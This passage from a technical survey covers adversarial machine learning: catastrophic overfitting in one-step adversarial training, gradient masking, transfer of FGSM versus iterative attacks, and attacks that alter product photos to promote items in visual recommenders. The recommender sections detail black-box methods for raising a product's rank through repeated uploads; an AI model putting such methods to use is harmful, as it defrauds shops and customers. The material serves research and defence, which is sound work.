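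A shorter step helps because the loss is closer to linear over a short distance. Huang and colleagues found that their curvature measure rises sharply just when PGD accuracy collapses during FGSM training, and stays low throughout PGD training. Their FGSM-trained ResNet-18 ended with 90.8% accuracy under FGSM and 9.1% under PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

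They also traced the change to one filter in a very small network with four filters. After the collapse, this filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no such filter in deep networks.

High curvature explains why FGSM stops finding the errors, but not why training leads to high curvature. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points to training images whose loss falls when FGSM attacks them, as in the example with losses of 0.5, 1.8 and 0.1. It finds a few such images before the collapse, and prevents the collapse with a penalty that discourages them. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond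 to a hidden trigger instead of the image's content. The FGSM perturbation acts as the trigger, much as in label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that the network forgets features that several classes share. The evidence is a comparison of networks before and after the collapse, so the forgetting could also be a consequence of the collapse.

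These accounts may describe different stages of the same process. There is a sharper disagreement about whether the collapse lowers the training loss. The jump in FGSM accuracy suggests that it does, since FGSM training minimizes loss on FGSM images. Pan argues that the collapse barely affects the loss. He compared the current weights with a running average of recent weights, which stayed robust during the collapse, and measured networks at points between the two. After the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. If the loss is this flat, training would not pull the weights back as they drift.

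Part of this flatness may come from Pan's use of label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of the target probability over all classes. With ten classes and the usual formula, even a perfect fit then has a loss of about 1.44, while guessing has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a change of 7.5% can be about a sixth of that range. Pan also made these measurements on plain FGSM training, but found that returning to the average weights does not fix the problem there. He attributes this to a steady drift that eventually moves the average too, so random drift alone cannot explain the original form of the problem.

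### Making one-step training reliable

Several remedies reduce curvature directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty of 1 − cos(∇J(x), ∇J(x + η)) to the loss, where η is a random change within the budget. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from zero to 28.9%, but made training about three times slower. Huang and colleagues penalised their own measure of curvature. At 8/255, their network reached 45.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.4% for a PGD-trained network, and took half as long to train.

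Other methods change the attack or compare the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. N-FGSM adds random noise larger than the budget before the step, LIET removes label information from training, and NuAT penalises differences between the clean and attacked outputs. The table shows results from Pan and Yao's benchmark for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with accuracies in per cent. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks described earlier.

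| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2 | 37.3 | 33 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7 | 43.1 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 47.8 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 | 48.0 | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 50.0 | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0 | 50.1 | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4 | 44.3 | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4 | 50.5 | 117 |

Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD attacks on separate validation images, so plain FGSM does not score zero. They conclude that good one-step methods match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, these methods do match or surpass PGD training without weight averaging. But the one-step methods used weight averaging, so the last row is the fairer comparison, and PGD is slightly ahead there.

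*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a one-step attack with an adaptive norm in place of the fixed L∞ norm. It adds only 2% overhead to FGSM training. When training also uses a noisy start and a term that keeps outputs consistent, the model reaches 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack in the same benchmark.

To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. He combined the reset with penalties on the difference between clean and attacked outputs. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The four runs with the reset averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack after about an hour of training each. Four successes are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could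 still be as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to timing. When he raised the threshold to ten points, the reset in one run came an epoch later and the network ended at 7.9%.

### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are a poor guide for attacks even though perturbations within the budget can still cause errors. FGSM training can produce masking by accident, but some defences have it built in. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three ways gradient masking happens. A defence may use operations without a usable derivative, add randomness that makes each gradient unreliable, or involve such long computations that gradients vanish or explode.

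Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A value of 100 becomes 96, and small changes to it usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD started from the clean image then leave the image unchanged at every budget, and both accuracy curves stay flat at the clean accuracy. But raising the value to 105 changes the rounded value to 112, so small changes can still cause errors.

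When a defence includes a rounding step, Athalye and colleagues round as usual to compute the output, but treat the rounded value as equal to the original when they compute the gradient. Against random defences, they average the gradient over many random draws. For very long computations, they rewrite the problem in variables that give usable gradients. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found masked gradients in seven. Their attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training showed no signs of masked gradients and kept an accuracy of 47%.

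Besides the budget-sweep checks described earlier, Athalye and colleagues list two other warning signs of masked gradients: a transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, or sampling 100,000 or more random points in the ball finds errors that gradient attacks miss. A model with none of these signs may still have masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about defences that inject random noise into the network. Huang and colleagues' FGSM-trained network also lacks one of the usual signs, a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, since PGD is far stronger against it.

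A short iterative attack can also overstate robustness. During the collapse Pan recorded, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD broke the network. Even 50 steps may not be enough. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the one-step method ELLE averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack over three runs, with standard deviations of 8.8 and 25.3 points. If two runs had similar results and the third was lower, the third scored about 37% under PGD and about 3% under AutoAttack.

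## Which attack works better on a model the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradients can attack a surrogate model and try the altered images on the target. Plain BIM beats FGSM on the surrogate, fooling it almost every time, but with common settings it is often worse than FGSM at fooling other networks. Newer iterative attacks designed to transfer between networks do much better than either.

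Dong and colleagues documented the reversal in their 2017 momentum paper, whose white-box results appear earlier in this report. They made adversarial images on one ImageNet network at ε = 16, with ten steps for BIM, and tested them on other networks. The table shows the percentage of images made on Inception v3 that fooled each target. The last target was trained on attacked images, including some made on other networks.

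| Target | FGSM | BIM | BIM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

The four ordinarily trained networks in the study form 12 pairs of surrogate and target. FGSM transferred better than BIM in 10 of them, and the momentum variant beat both in all 12.

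Dong and colleagues also varied the budget from 1 to 40 for adversarial images made on Inception v3 and tested on ResNet-152. The success rates of all three attacks rose roughly linearly with the budget, and the momentum attack's rose fastest. On Inception v3, however, FGSM's success rate fell at large budgets. Enlarging a step that already overshoots on the surrogate can therefore still make it more effective against another network.

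### Why more steps can hurt

Dong and colleagues attribute BIM's poor transfer to overfitting. Different networks learn similar decision boundaries, but each may also have small regions where it misclassifies inputs that the others get right. BIM follows the surrogate's gradient closely and can end up in one of these regions, much as a model can memorise its training data without learning to generalise. FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image, which is too coarse to lead it there.

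The earlier two-coordinate example shows how the ranking can reverse between the surrogate and the target. The surrogate's loss changes by a + b − b²/8, and the budget is 12. FGSM moves to (12, 12) and raises this loss by 6, while the ideal iterative attack moves to (12, 4) and raises it by 14. Suppose the target's loss has no curvature and changes by a + b. The same FGSM perturbation then raises the target's loss by 24, and the iterative one raises it by only 16.

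The iterative attack stopped raising b because of a curve that only the surrogate has. Stopping early also shortened its perturbation, to an L2 length of 12.6 instead of 17.0, so either overfitting to the surrogate or the smaller perturbation could explain its weaker result on the target. If some other quirk of the surrogate had led the attack to (12, −12), its perturbation would have been as long as FGSM's but the gain on the target would have been zero, which only overfitting could explain.

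*A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) puts the overfitting account in mathematical terms. It argues that perturbations transfer badly when they depend on interactions between pixels, and that taking many steps strengthens these interactions. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) writes the interaction between changes δₐ and δ_b to two pixel values as

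δₐ H_ab δ_b

where H_ab is the entry for those two values in the surrogate's Hessian. This is the part of the loss that comes from making both changes together. An iterative attack can find combinations that work well on the surrogate, because each new gradient reflects the changes it has already made. A target with a different Hessian may not respond to them. Both papers make the one-step and multi-step perturbations similar in size before comparing them, so in theory the difference does not depend on size.

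### What momentum repairs

BIM forgets each gradient as soon as it has taken a step. Dong and colleagues' variant, called MI-FGSM, keeps a running total:

g₀ = 0,  gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ controls how much of the earlier total carries over. With μ = 0 the method is BIM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the gradients so far. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm puts them on a common scale, since their magnitudes vary between steps. Dong and colleagues tried values of μ from 0 to 2 and found that transfer worked best at about 1.

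Suppose an attack takes four steps of ε/4, and the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, −1, 2 and −1 in some small unit. BIM moves the value up, down, up and down, which leaves it where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the value moves up at every step and reaches the budget limit, ε.

Momentum therefore keeps brief changes in the gradient from reversing the attack's direction. Dong and colleagues confirmed that the momentum attack's direction varies less from step to step than BIM's, and argue that this helps it escape regions of error specific to the surrogate. The example also shows that a steadier direction produces a larger perturbation, which they mention as another possible explanation.

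### Does FGSM win because it uses more of the budget?

FGSM changes nearly every pixel value of a photograph by the full ε, while BIM changes many by less. Both attacks stay within the same L∞ limit, but FGSM's perturbation has a larger L2 norm.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, measured this difference as the root mean square change per pixel value, which is the L2 length divided by √N. At ε = 16, it was about 7 levels for PGD and about 12 for PGD with momentum, while FGSM comes close to the maximum of 16. They then compared seven ways of turning gradients into steps, including plain gradient steps and momentum. When they stopped every attack at a root mean square change of 15, almost all transferred equally well to nine other networks.

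In another test, the attacks stopped at the same surrogate loss instead. Plain gradient steps produced larger perturbations than momentum did, and also transferred better. This suggests that much of momentum's usual lead over BIM comes from the size of its perturbations. Neither test includes FGSM, so neither directly compares one-step with iterative attacks. A root mean square change of 15 also leaves little room for the change to vary in size between pixels, because most values must be close to the limit of 16.

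The number of steps also affects the size of the perturbation, which complicates one of Dong and colleagues' main pieces of evidence for overfitting. As they raised the number of BIM steps from one to ten, transfer success gradually fell, while with momentum it stayed high. In their algorithm the step sizes add up to exactly ε, so BIM with one step is FGSM. With more steps, the change to a pixel can reverse direction more often, and any reversal leaves the total change below ε. Adding steps can therefore both fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate and make it smaller.

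In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects better by keeping the step size fixed as they added steps. They generated adversarial images on ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255 and tested them on several other networks. BIM's transfer success rose with the number of steps and eventually overtook FGSM's. They conclude that BIM transfers poorly when it takes too few steps, rather than too many. Transfer success also correlated strongly with the perturbation's L2 length, but they point out that length can't be the only factor, since BIM would then never beat FGSM.

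The same reasoning applies to the momentum attack. Its perturbations are larger than BIM's, which may explain why it beats BIM. But they are smaller than FGSM's, so it must beat FGSM by finding a better direction.

Dong and colleagues' tests with several surrogates support this point. They averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the combination, and tested the resulting images on a fourth. BIM fooled the fourth network on 43.5% to 72.1% of images, depending on which network they held out, compared with 35.9% to 45.7% for FGSM. A perturbation that must fool three networks can rely less on the quirks of any one, so extra steps are more likely to find directions that the networks share. With six surrogates and an L2 budget, the iterative attack transferred better to three of four ordinarily trained networks, but the one-step attack transferred better to all three adversarially trained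 ones.

Attacks on commercial systems also suggest that perturbation size matters. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked image services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google, using 180 combinations of surrogate, training data and attack. One-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones, and success was much more closely related to L2 length than to L∞ size. However, some of the iterative attacks are designed to find the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so they tend to produce short perturbations that only just cross its decision boundary. The correlation therefore partly reflects the fact that the attacks were designed for different goals.

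More steps do not help every attack. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that adding steps can reduce transfer success, even for attacks that use momentum, and recommends plotting success against the number of steps. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that the best number of steps differs between attacks. One momentum attack, which corrects each gradient using others from nearby points, kept improving as the number of steps grew. A comparison at ten steps may therefore show one attack at its best and another well below its best.

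### From a neural network to a random forest

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, tested transfer from a small neural network to a random forest that classifies program files as malicious or harmless. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, which compare features with fixed thresholds, so it has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. They trained the neural network, their surrogate, on the labels that the forest assigned. Each file had 30 features, such as its size and the number of libraries it imports. The budget ε is measured in standard deviations of each feature, and PGD took ten steps of ε/4.

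The FGSM and PGD columns of the table show how often the forest misclassified the altered files. The next column gives the L2 length of PGD's perturbations as a share of FGSM's. The last column gives an estimate, calculated from the other figures, of how often FGSM would succeed if its perturbations were as short as PGD's.

| Budget ε | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | PGD's relative length | FGSM at PGD's length (%) |
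|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9 | 16.0 | 0.84 | 17.8 |
| 0.02 | 23.2 | 19.7 | 0.82 | 21.6 |
| 0.03 | 28.6 | 24.4 | 0.80 | 25.4 |
| 0.05 | 32.1 | 27.8 | 0.79 | 30.3 |
| 0.075 | 38.9 | 32.5 | 0.79 | 34.6 |
| 0.10 | 45.4 | 36.2 | 0.78 | 39.7 |
| 0.15 | 52.9 | 43.7 | 0.78 | 47.8 |
| 0.20 | 52.7 | 45.2 | 0.77 | 52.9 |

FGSM does better at every budget. Its success rate peaks at 52.89% at ε = 0.15, while PGD's highest rate is 45.19% at ε = 0.20. These rates include files that the forest would misclassify anyway, which make up 11.8% of the clean test set.

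Alevcan and colleagues report that PGD's perturbations are 21.4% smaller on average, although the eight ratios they list average out to 20.4%. At ε = 0.10, PGD's perturbations are the same size as those FGSM would produce with a budget of about 0.078. Interpolating between the measured budgets gives FGSM a success rate of 39.7% at that size, so the difference in size accounts for 5.7 of the 9.2 points between the attacks. It accounts for about half of the gap across all eight budgets, but for none of it at ε = 0.20, because FGSM's success rate is flat there.

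Alevcan and colleagues attribute FGSM's lead to PGD overfitting the surrogate. That could account for the other half, but their figures do not show it. If PGD fitted the surrogate more closely, it should fool the surrogate more often than FGSM does. But their reported ratios of each attack's success on the forest to its success on the surrogate imply that both attacks fooled the surrogate about 66% of the time at every budget. It is implausible that a gradient attack's success rate would stay the same while the budget grows twentyfold, so these ratios may contain an error.

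The study also covers only one surrogate and one forest. Alevcan and colleagues altered the lists of features rather than the programs themselves, so some altered lists may not correspond to any working program.

### Does plain FGSM still have an advantage?

The one-step attack still has an advantage over BIM when BIM's steps add up to only ε. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks. In its untargeted tests, the budget was 16/255 and iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255. The table shows the percentage of images that each target model misclassified when the attacks were computed on ResNet-50. ViT and Swin are transformers, and the average covers all 12 targets other than ResNet-50.

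| Target | FGSM | BIM | BIM with momentum | MEF | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 95.3 | 98.8 |
| Inception v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 91.4 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 68.4 | 90.6 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 | 88.3 | 96.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.0 | 39.7 | 40.6 | 47.6 | 60.9 |
| Average of 12 targets | 28.7 | 21.7 | 33.1 | 75.7 | 90.4 |

FGSM beats BIM on all 12 targets and loses to the momentum variant on 11. The two newer attacks, MEF and OPS, do far better. MEF searches for perturbations whose loss remains high when the image changes slightly, which helps it avoid narrow peaks that other networks may lack. OPS computes gradients through random image transformations and perturbations, so its result doesn't depend too much on one exact version of the image. Both methods aim to reduce overfitting to the surrogate, and their success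 suggests that this overfitting hinders transfer.

The pixel-interaction theory has less support here. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an attack that penalises interactions transferred only about as well as an ordinary momentum attack. The adversarially trained network is less vulnerable than its row suggests, because the measure includes images that a target would misclassify without an attack. The first three attacks have nearly identical rates, which suggests that such images make up much of the total.

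Wang and colleagues match the attacks only by L∞ budget, not by L2 length. FGSM already uses close to the greatest L2 length the budget allows, so a difference in length can't explain why MEF and OPS beat it. Shortening FGSM's perturbations to match the others would probably widen that gap, and it could shrink or eliminate FGSM's lead over BIM.

Changes of equal L2 length may still differ in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues compared 23 transfer attacks under the same L∞ limit and found almost all of them more visible than PGD on five measures of image quality. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) therefore also compares attacks at equal success rates, using several measures of how visible or unnatural the changes look.

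Momentum also beats FGSM on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025), Inception v3's accuracy falls from 98.6% to 92.6% under FGSM and 91.0% with momentum at a budget of 0.01. At 0.03, it falls to 67.5% and 64.4%. Tripling the budget makes the accuracy drop under FGSM about five times as large, so the roughly linear growth that Dong and colleagues observed does not hold everywhere.

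However, Zhao and colleagues found that DI, an early method that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, outperformed newer attacks when all of them used the same number of image copies. Many recent attacks are strong partly because they use such copies, and each copy needs its own gradient. With ten steps and 20 copies per step, an attack computes 200 gradients for each image, while FGSM computes one.

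## How can altering a product photo raise its place in a recommender?

Online shops rank products separately for each customer, and many let sellers upload their own photos. If the ranking depends partly on the photo, a seller can try to move a product up by changing the pixels slightly. The network that processes the photo may be public, so the seller can download it, but the part of the system that learns customers' tastes is often private.

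### From photo to score

A recommender computes a score for each pair of user and item, and shows each user the K items with the highest scores. Many recommenders learn these scores only from past purchases or clicks, which doesn't work for a new product that has none. *VBPR* (He and McAuley, 2015) uses product photos to reduce this cold-start problem. It runs each photo through an image classifier trained on ImageNet and takes the output of one of the classifier's last layers, a list of 4,096 numbers, as the item's feature vector f_i. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

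VBPR, short for visual Bayesian personalized ranking, computes the score of item i for user u as

s(u, i) = c + b_u + b_i + γ_u·γ_i + θ_u·(E f_i) + v·f_i

The constant c is the same for all scores, b_u is the same for all of one user's scores, and b_i is higher for generally popular items. The vectors γ_u and γ_i, learned from past choices, describe the user's tastes and the item's properties, and their dot product is large when the tastes and properties match. The last two terms depend on the photo. The matrix E condenses the 4,096 features into far fewer visual dimensions, such as 20, and θ_u contains the user's taste for each dimension. The vector v represents what users in general like in a photo.

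For user u, the two photo terms add up to w_u·f_i, where w_u = Eᵀθ_u + v. If a new photo changes the features by Δf, the score changes by w_u·Δf. With three features, for example, if w_u is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the new photo changes the features by (2, −1, 0), the score rises by 1.2, whatever it was before.

To train the model, He and McAuley repeatedly drew a user u, an item i the user had chosen, and an item j the user had not. They adjusted the vectors to lower −ln σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen item leads by 2. It depends only on score differences, so c and b_u cancel out. On women's clothing from Amazon, the model ranked a chosen item above an unchosen one 70% of the time without photos and 78% with them. For items with little purchase history, the figures were 53% and 68%. Photos therefore help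 most with new products, which makes those products a natural target for attacks.

### How AMR's training differs

Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, proposed a version of VBPR with adversarial training, called AMR. They start from a trained VBPR model and continue training with the loss

L + λL′

Here L is the ordinary VBPR loss, L′ is the same loss after an attack, and λ is the weight of L′. The attack is the one-step L2 attack described earlier, with budget ε, but it changes the feature vectors instead of the pixels. AMR also uses a single vector per user, so the score becomes γ_u·(γ_i + E f_i).

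For a single triple of user, chosen item and other item, one gradient step finds the exact worst case, as with logistic regression, although Tang and colleagues describe the step as an approximation. It is exact because the loss rises as the gap between the two items' scores shrinks, and that gap is linear in the features. The step narrows the gap by 2ε‖Eᵀγ_u‖₂. More steps could help only when the same item appears in several triples whose gradients with respect to its features point in different directions.

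The adversarial training attacked the image features because attacking the pixels would require passing gradients through the image network throughout training. It would also mean training that network on sparse purchase data, which could cause overfitting. But attacking only the features leaves the network as fragile as before, so a small change in pixels may move the features much further than the budget used in training.

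AMR also made recommendations more accurate. On images from Pinterest, the share of users whose held-out image appeared in the top ten of 1,000 candidates rose from 18.3% to 20.3%.

### Changing the apparent category

Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020), in *TAaMR*, attacked the extractor through its original task, classification. They used targeted FGSM or PGD to alter photos from a rarely recommended category, such as socks, so that the classifier would label them as a popular category, such as running shoes. A photo labeled as a running shoe should also have features like those of a running shoe, so the recommender should score it more like one.

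In *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders*, Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to three fashion datasets. On Amazon's men's products, they altered photos of sandals so that they would be classified as running shoes, which filled more than four times as many places in users' top-50 lists as sandals did. They assumed an attacker who knows the extractor completely, sees all recommendation lists and can replace photos on the shop's servers, but does not need the recommender's learned vectors.

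They then trained a new recommender on the altered photos. Merra (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, calls this poisoning, and uses evasion for attacks that alter the photo after training. Retraining makes the effect harder to predict, because every vector in the recommender can change. Retraining may even work against the attacker, because the new model learns from purchase records in which customers rarely bought the sandals, whose features now resemble those of running shoes.

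Changing the label a classifier gives a product photo does not guarantee that the recommender will rank the product higher. Anelli and colleagues also used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that produces the chosen label. It made the classifier label 89% of the attacked sandals as running shoes, but the sandals' share of VBPR's top-20 lists fell from 0.64% to 0.60%.

One reason is that the label and the score depend on the features in different ways. In networks such as ResNet-50, which Anelli and colleagues used, the last layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the features. The label changes to running shoes once that class has the highest logit, even if the features are still unlike those of most running shoes. VBPR weights the same features by w_u, which may point in quite a different direction from the running-shoe class's weights.

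### Raising the score directly

An attacker can avoid this mismatch by following the gradient of the score itself. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, split that gradient with the chain rule:

∂s/∂x = ∂s/∂f · ∂f/∂x

The factor ∂f/∂x describes how the features change with the pixels x, and backpropagation through the extractor computes its contribution to the gradient. The factor ∂s/∂f describes how the score changes with the features. For VBPR, this second factor is w_u, which does not depend on the photo, so any curvature in the attacker's problem comes from the extractor.

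The white-box attacker knows the whole system and repeatedly moves each pixel by one brightness level in the direction that raises the item's score. This is BIM with the score in place of the loss. The attack stops after 20 steps because the noise becomes noticeable beyond that, so no pixel value changes by more than 20 levels. The recommender and the scores of all other items stay the same.

Without access to the recommender, the attacker must estimate ∂s/∂f. Cohen and colleagues do this by uploading slightly altered versions of the photo and recording how the score changes. The attacker computes each version's features with a copy of the extractor, which gives one linear equation per version:

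Δf_k · g = Δs_k

where g is the unknown gradient. With 2,048 features, an exact solution needs 2,048 versions. Cohen and colleagues used far fewer and chose the shortest g that fits the equations. If the shop shows only ranks, they replace each score with 1 − r/N, where r is the item's rank among N items. In that case, using all 2,048 versions made the attack fail, which they attribute to overfitting. VBPR's scores are exactly linear in the features, so the errors being fitted probably come from the rough conversion of ranks into scores.

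The attack was tested on 100 random user-item pairs. The black-box versions used 32 uploads in each of 20 steps, or 640 in total. The table shows how often the item reached the user's top 20 under VBPR.

| What the attacker knows besides the extractor | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| The whole recommender | 91% | 60% |
| The user's scores | 58% | 27% |
| The user's full ranking | 53% | 27% |
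| The top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

Attacks generally work better when the attacker knows more, although the last electronics result is an exception. Photos improved VBPR's accuracy by only 2% for electronics, compared with 23% for clothing, yet the white-box attack still succeeded for most electronics pairs. A shop can therefore expose itself to attack by adding photos that hardly improve its recommendations.

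Promoting an item to everyone is harder than promoting it to one user, because all users see the same photo but have different vectors w_u. When Cohen and colleagues altered the photo to raise the item's score for one random user after another, changes that raised it for some users lowered it for many others. They did better by focusing on users for whom the item already ranked closer to the top.

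Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, studied new products that the recommender had never seen in training. They argue that this is the attacker's best opportunity, since a shop could forbid sellers to change a photo once people have started buying the product. They compared three attacks:

- INSA, the insider attack, raises the sum of all users' scores.
- EXPA, the expert attack, makes the photo's features as similar as possible to those of a popular item.
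- SEMA, the semantic attack, shows the popular item in the photo itself, for example by pasting in a picture of bestselling jeans next to the shoes for sale. It needs no gradients and no hidden perturbation.

The table compares what these attacks require.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Is the recommender retrained on the altered photos? |
|---|---|---|
| Category attack (Anelli and colleagues) | The extractor and the recommendation lists | Yes |
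| White-box score attack (Cohen and colleagues) | The extractor and the recommender | No |
| Black-box score attack (Cohen and colleagues) | The extractor, and scores or ranks for a user account | No |
| INSA (Liu and Larson) | The extractor and the recommender's learned vectors | No |
| EXPA (Liu and Larson) | The extractor and one popular item | No |
| SEMA (Liu and Larson) | One popular item | No |

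On Amazon's men's clothing, an average new item appeared in VBPR's top five for 0.17% of users. This rose to 26.8% under INSA, 1.5% under EXPA and 0.27% under SEMA. Liu and Larson also tried photos that fool a classifier into seeing a popular category, again without retraining. Across three recommenders and two datasets, these photos changed the share of users by less than two percentage points, while INSA raised it by 8 to 94 points. Attacking the score is therefore much more effective than attacking the label, but INSA needs information that only an insider is likely to have.

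With AMR, INSA still brought new items into the top five for 74.8% of users, more than under plain VBPR. However, Liu and Larson describe AMR's training as perturbing the model's parameters, whereas Tang and colleagues perturb the image features, so the result may not carry over exactly to the original method.

Some newer attacks combine several kinds of data. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) combines changes to product images with user interactions. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) cites VENOMREC, a poisoning attack that promotes chosen items in recommenders built on multimodal language models, which process images as well as text. As a defense, *Band Together* (2026) proposes adversarial training coordinated across data types to resist promotion attacks made after training.

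### Why a higher score may not change the list

A targeted attack on a classifier succeeds once the input crosses the boundary into the target class, but a VBPR score keeps rising in proportion to how far the features move along w_u. A fixed pixel budget still limits the score, because the attack can reach only certain feature vectors.

The seller, however, benefits from the item's rank, which changes only when its score passes a competitor's. Suppose the ninth item in a user's list scores 5.6 and the tenth scores 5.0. The attacker raises the score of either of two products, A or B, by 1.2, as in the earlier example.

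| | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 4.1 | 14 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Product B | 2.6 | 300 | 3.8 | 60 |

Product A enters the top ten by passing only four competitors, while Product B passes 240 and remains outside it. Another gain of 1.3 would bring B to 5.1 and into the top ten. A further gain for A could only move it up within the list.

Cohen and colleagues saw the same effect when they gave an item the photo of the most popular product in its category. The item rose by thousands of places on average but almost never reached the top of a list. Even a perfect copy of a popular photo doesn't change the item's own b_i and γ_i, which also contribute to its score.

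### Measuring promotion

The category hit ratio, CHR@K, is the share of places in users' top-K lists that items from the attacked category occupy. For one user it is

CHR@K = (number of attacked-category items in the top K) / K

and the reported figure is the average over users. It can't exceed 1, and if the category has only n items and n is smaller than K, it can't exceed n/K. Anelli and colleagues' tables contain values above 1, so they are presumably percentages. CHR@K ignores the order within the list, so moving a sandal from 20th to first place does not change CHR@20.

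The attack hit ratio, HR@K, is the share of attacked pairs of user and item for which the item is in the user's top K. Its ceiling is 1 when each item is attacked separately. It differs from the hit ratio that Tang and colleagues used, which measures accuracy by checking whether the list contains an item that the user really chose. If a category has n items and the attacker alters them all, the two attack measures are related by

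CHR@K = n × HR@K / K

For example, if 100 sandals each appear in the top-20 lists of 1% of users, the average list contains one sandal, so CHR@20 is 5%.

Prediction shift is the average change in the attacked items' scores over all users. Its definition sets no upper limit, so it can keep growing after the hit ratio reaches its maximum. It can also grow while the hit ratio stays at zero, as with product B. It may therefore be a poor measure of changes in rank. In Liu and Larson's results on men's clothing, INSA and EXPA raised VBPR's scores by almost the same amount on average, 3.27 and 3.16, but INSA put items into the top five about 18 times as often. The average doesn't show which users' scores rose or how close the items already were to the top of those users' lists. Score scales also differ, so prediction shifts are comparable only within the same recommender and dataset.

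Feature loss measures what happens before the recommender computes a score. For F features, it is

FL = ‖f′ − f‖₂² / F

where f and f′ are the feature vectors before and after the attack. It has no fixed ceiling either. (Anelli and colleagues' table gives values 1,000 times larger than their text does, and Merra's thesis labels the corresponding table as multiplied by 1,000.) If the recommender stays fixed, feature loss limits how much a VBPR score can change:

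|Δs| ≤ ‖w_u‖₂ · √(F × FL)

With 2,048 features and a feature loss of 0.01, the features move a distance of about 4.5. If w_u has length 0.5, the score can rise by at most about 2.3, and only if the features move exactly along w_u. Moving the same distance in the opposite direction lowers the score by about 2.3, and moving at a right angle to w_u leaves it unchanged.

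## Do larger budgets and more steps promote items further?

Doubling the perturbation budget usually lets PGD promote products further, even when the classifier already mislabels almost every attacked photo. FGSM gains less from a larger budget and sometimes promotes nothing, at least when it works by changing the category the classifier assigns. If the attacker can follow the gradient of the recommender's score instead, a single step often raises that score.

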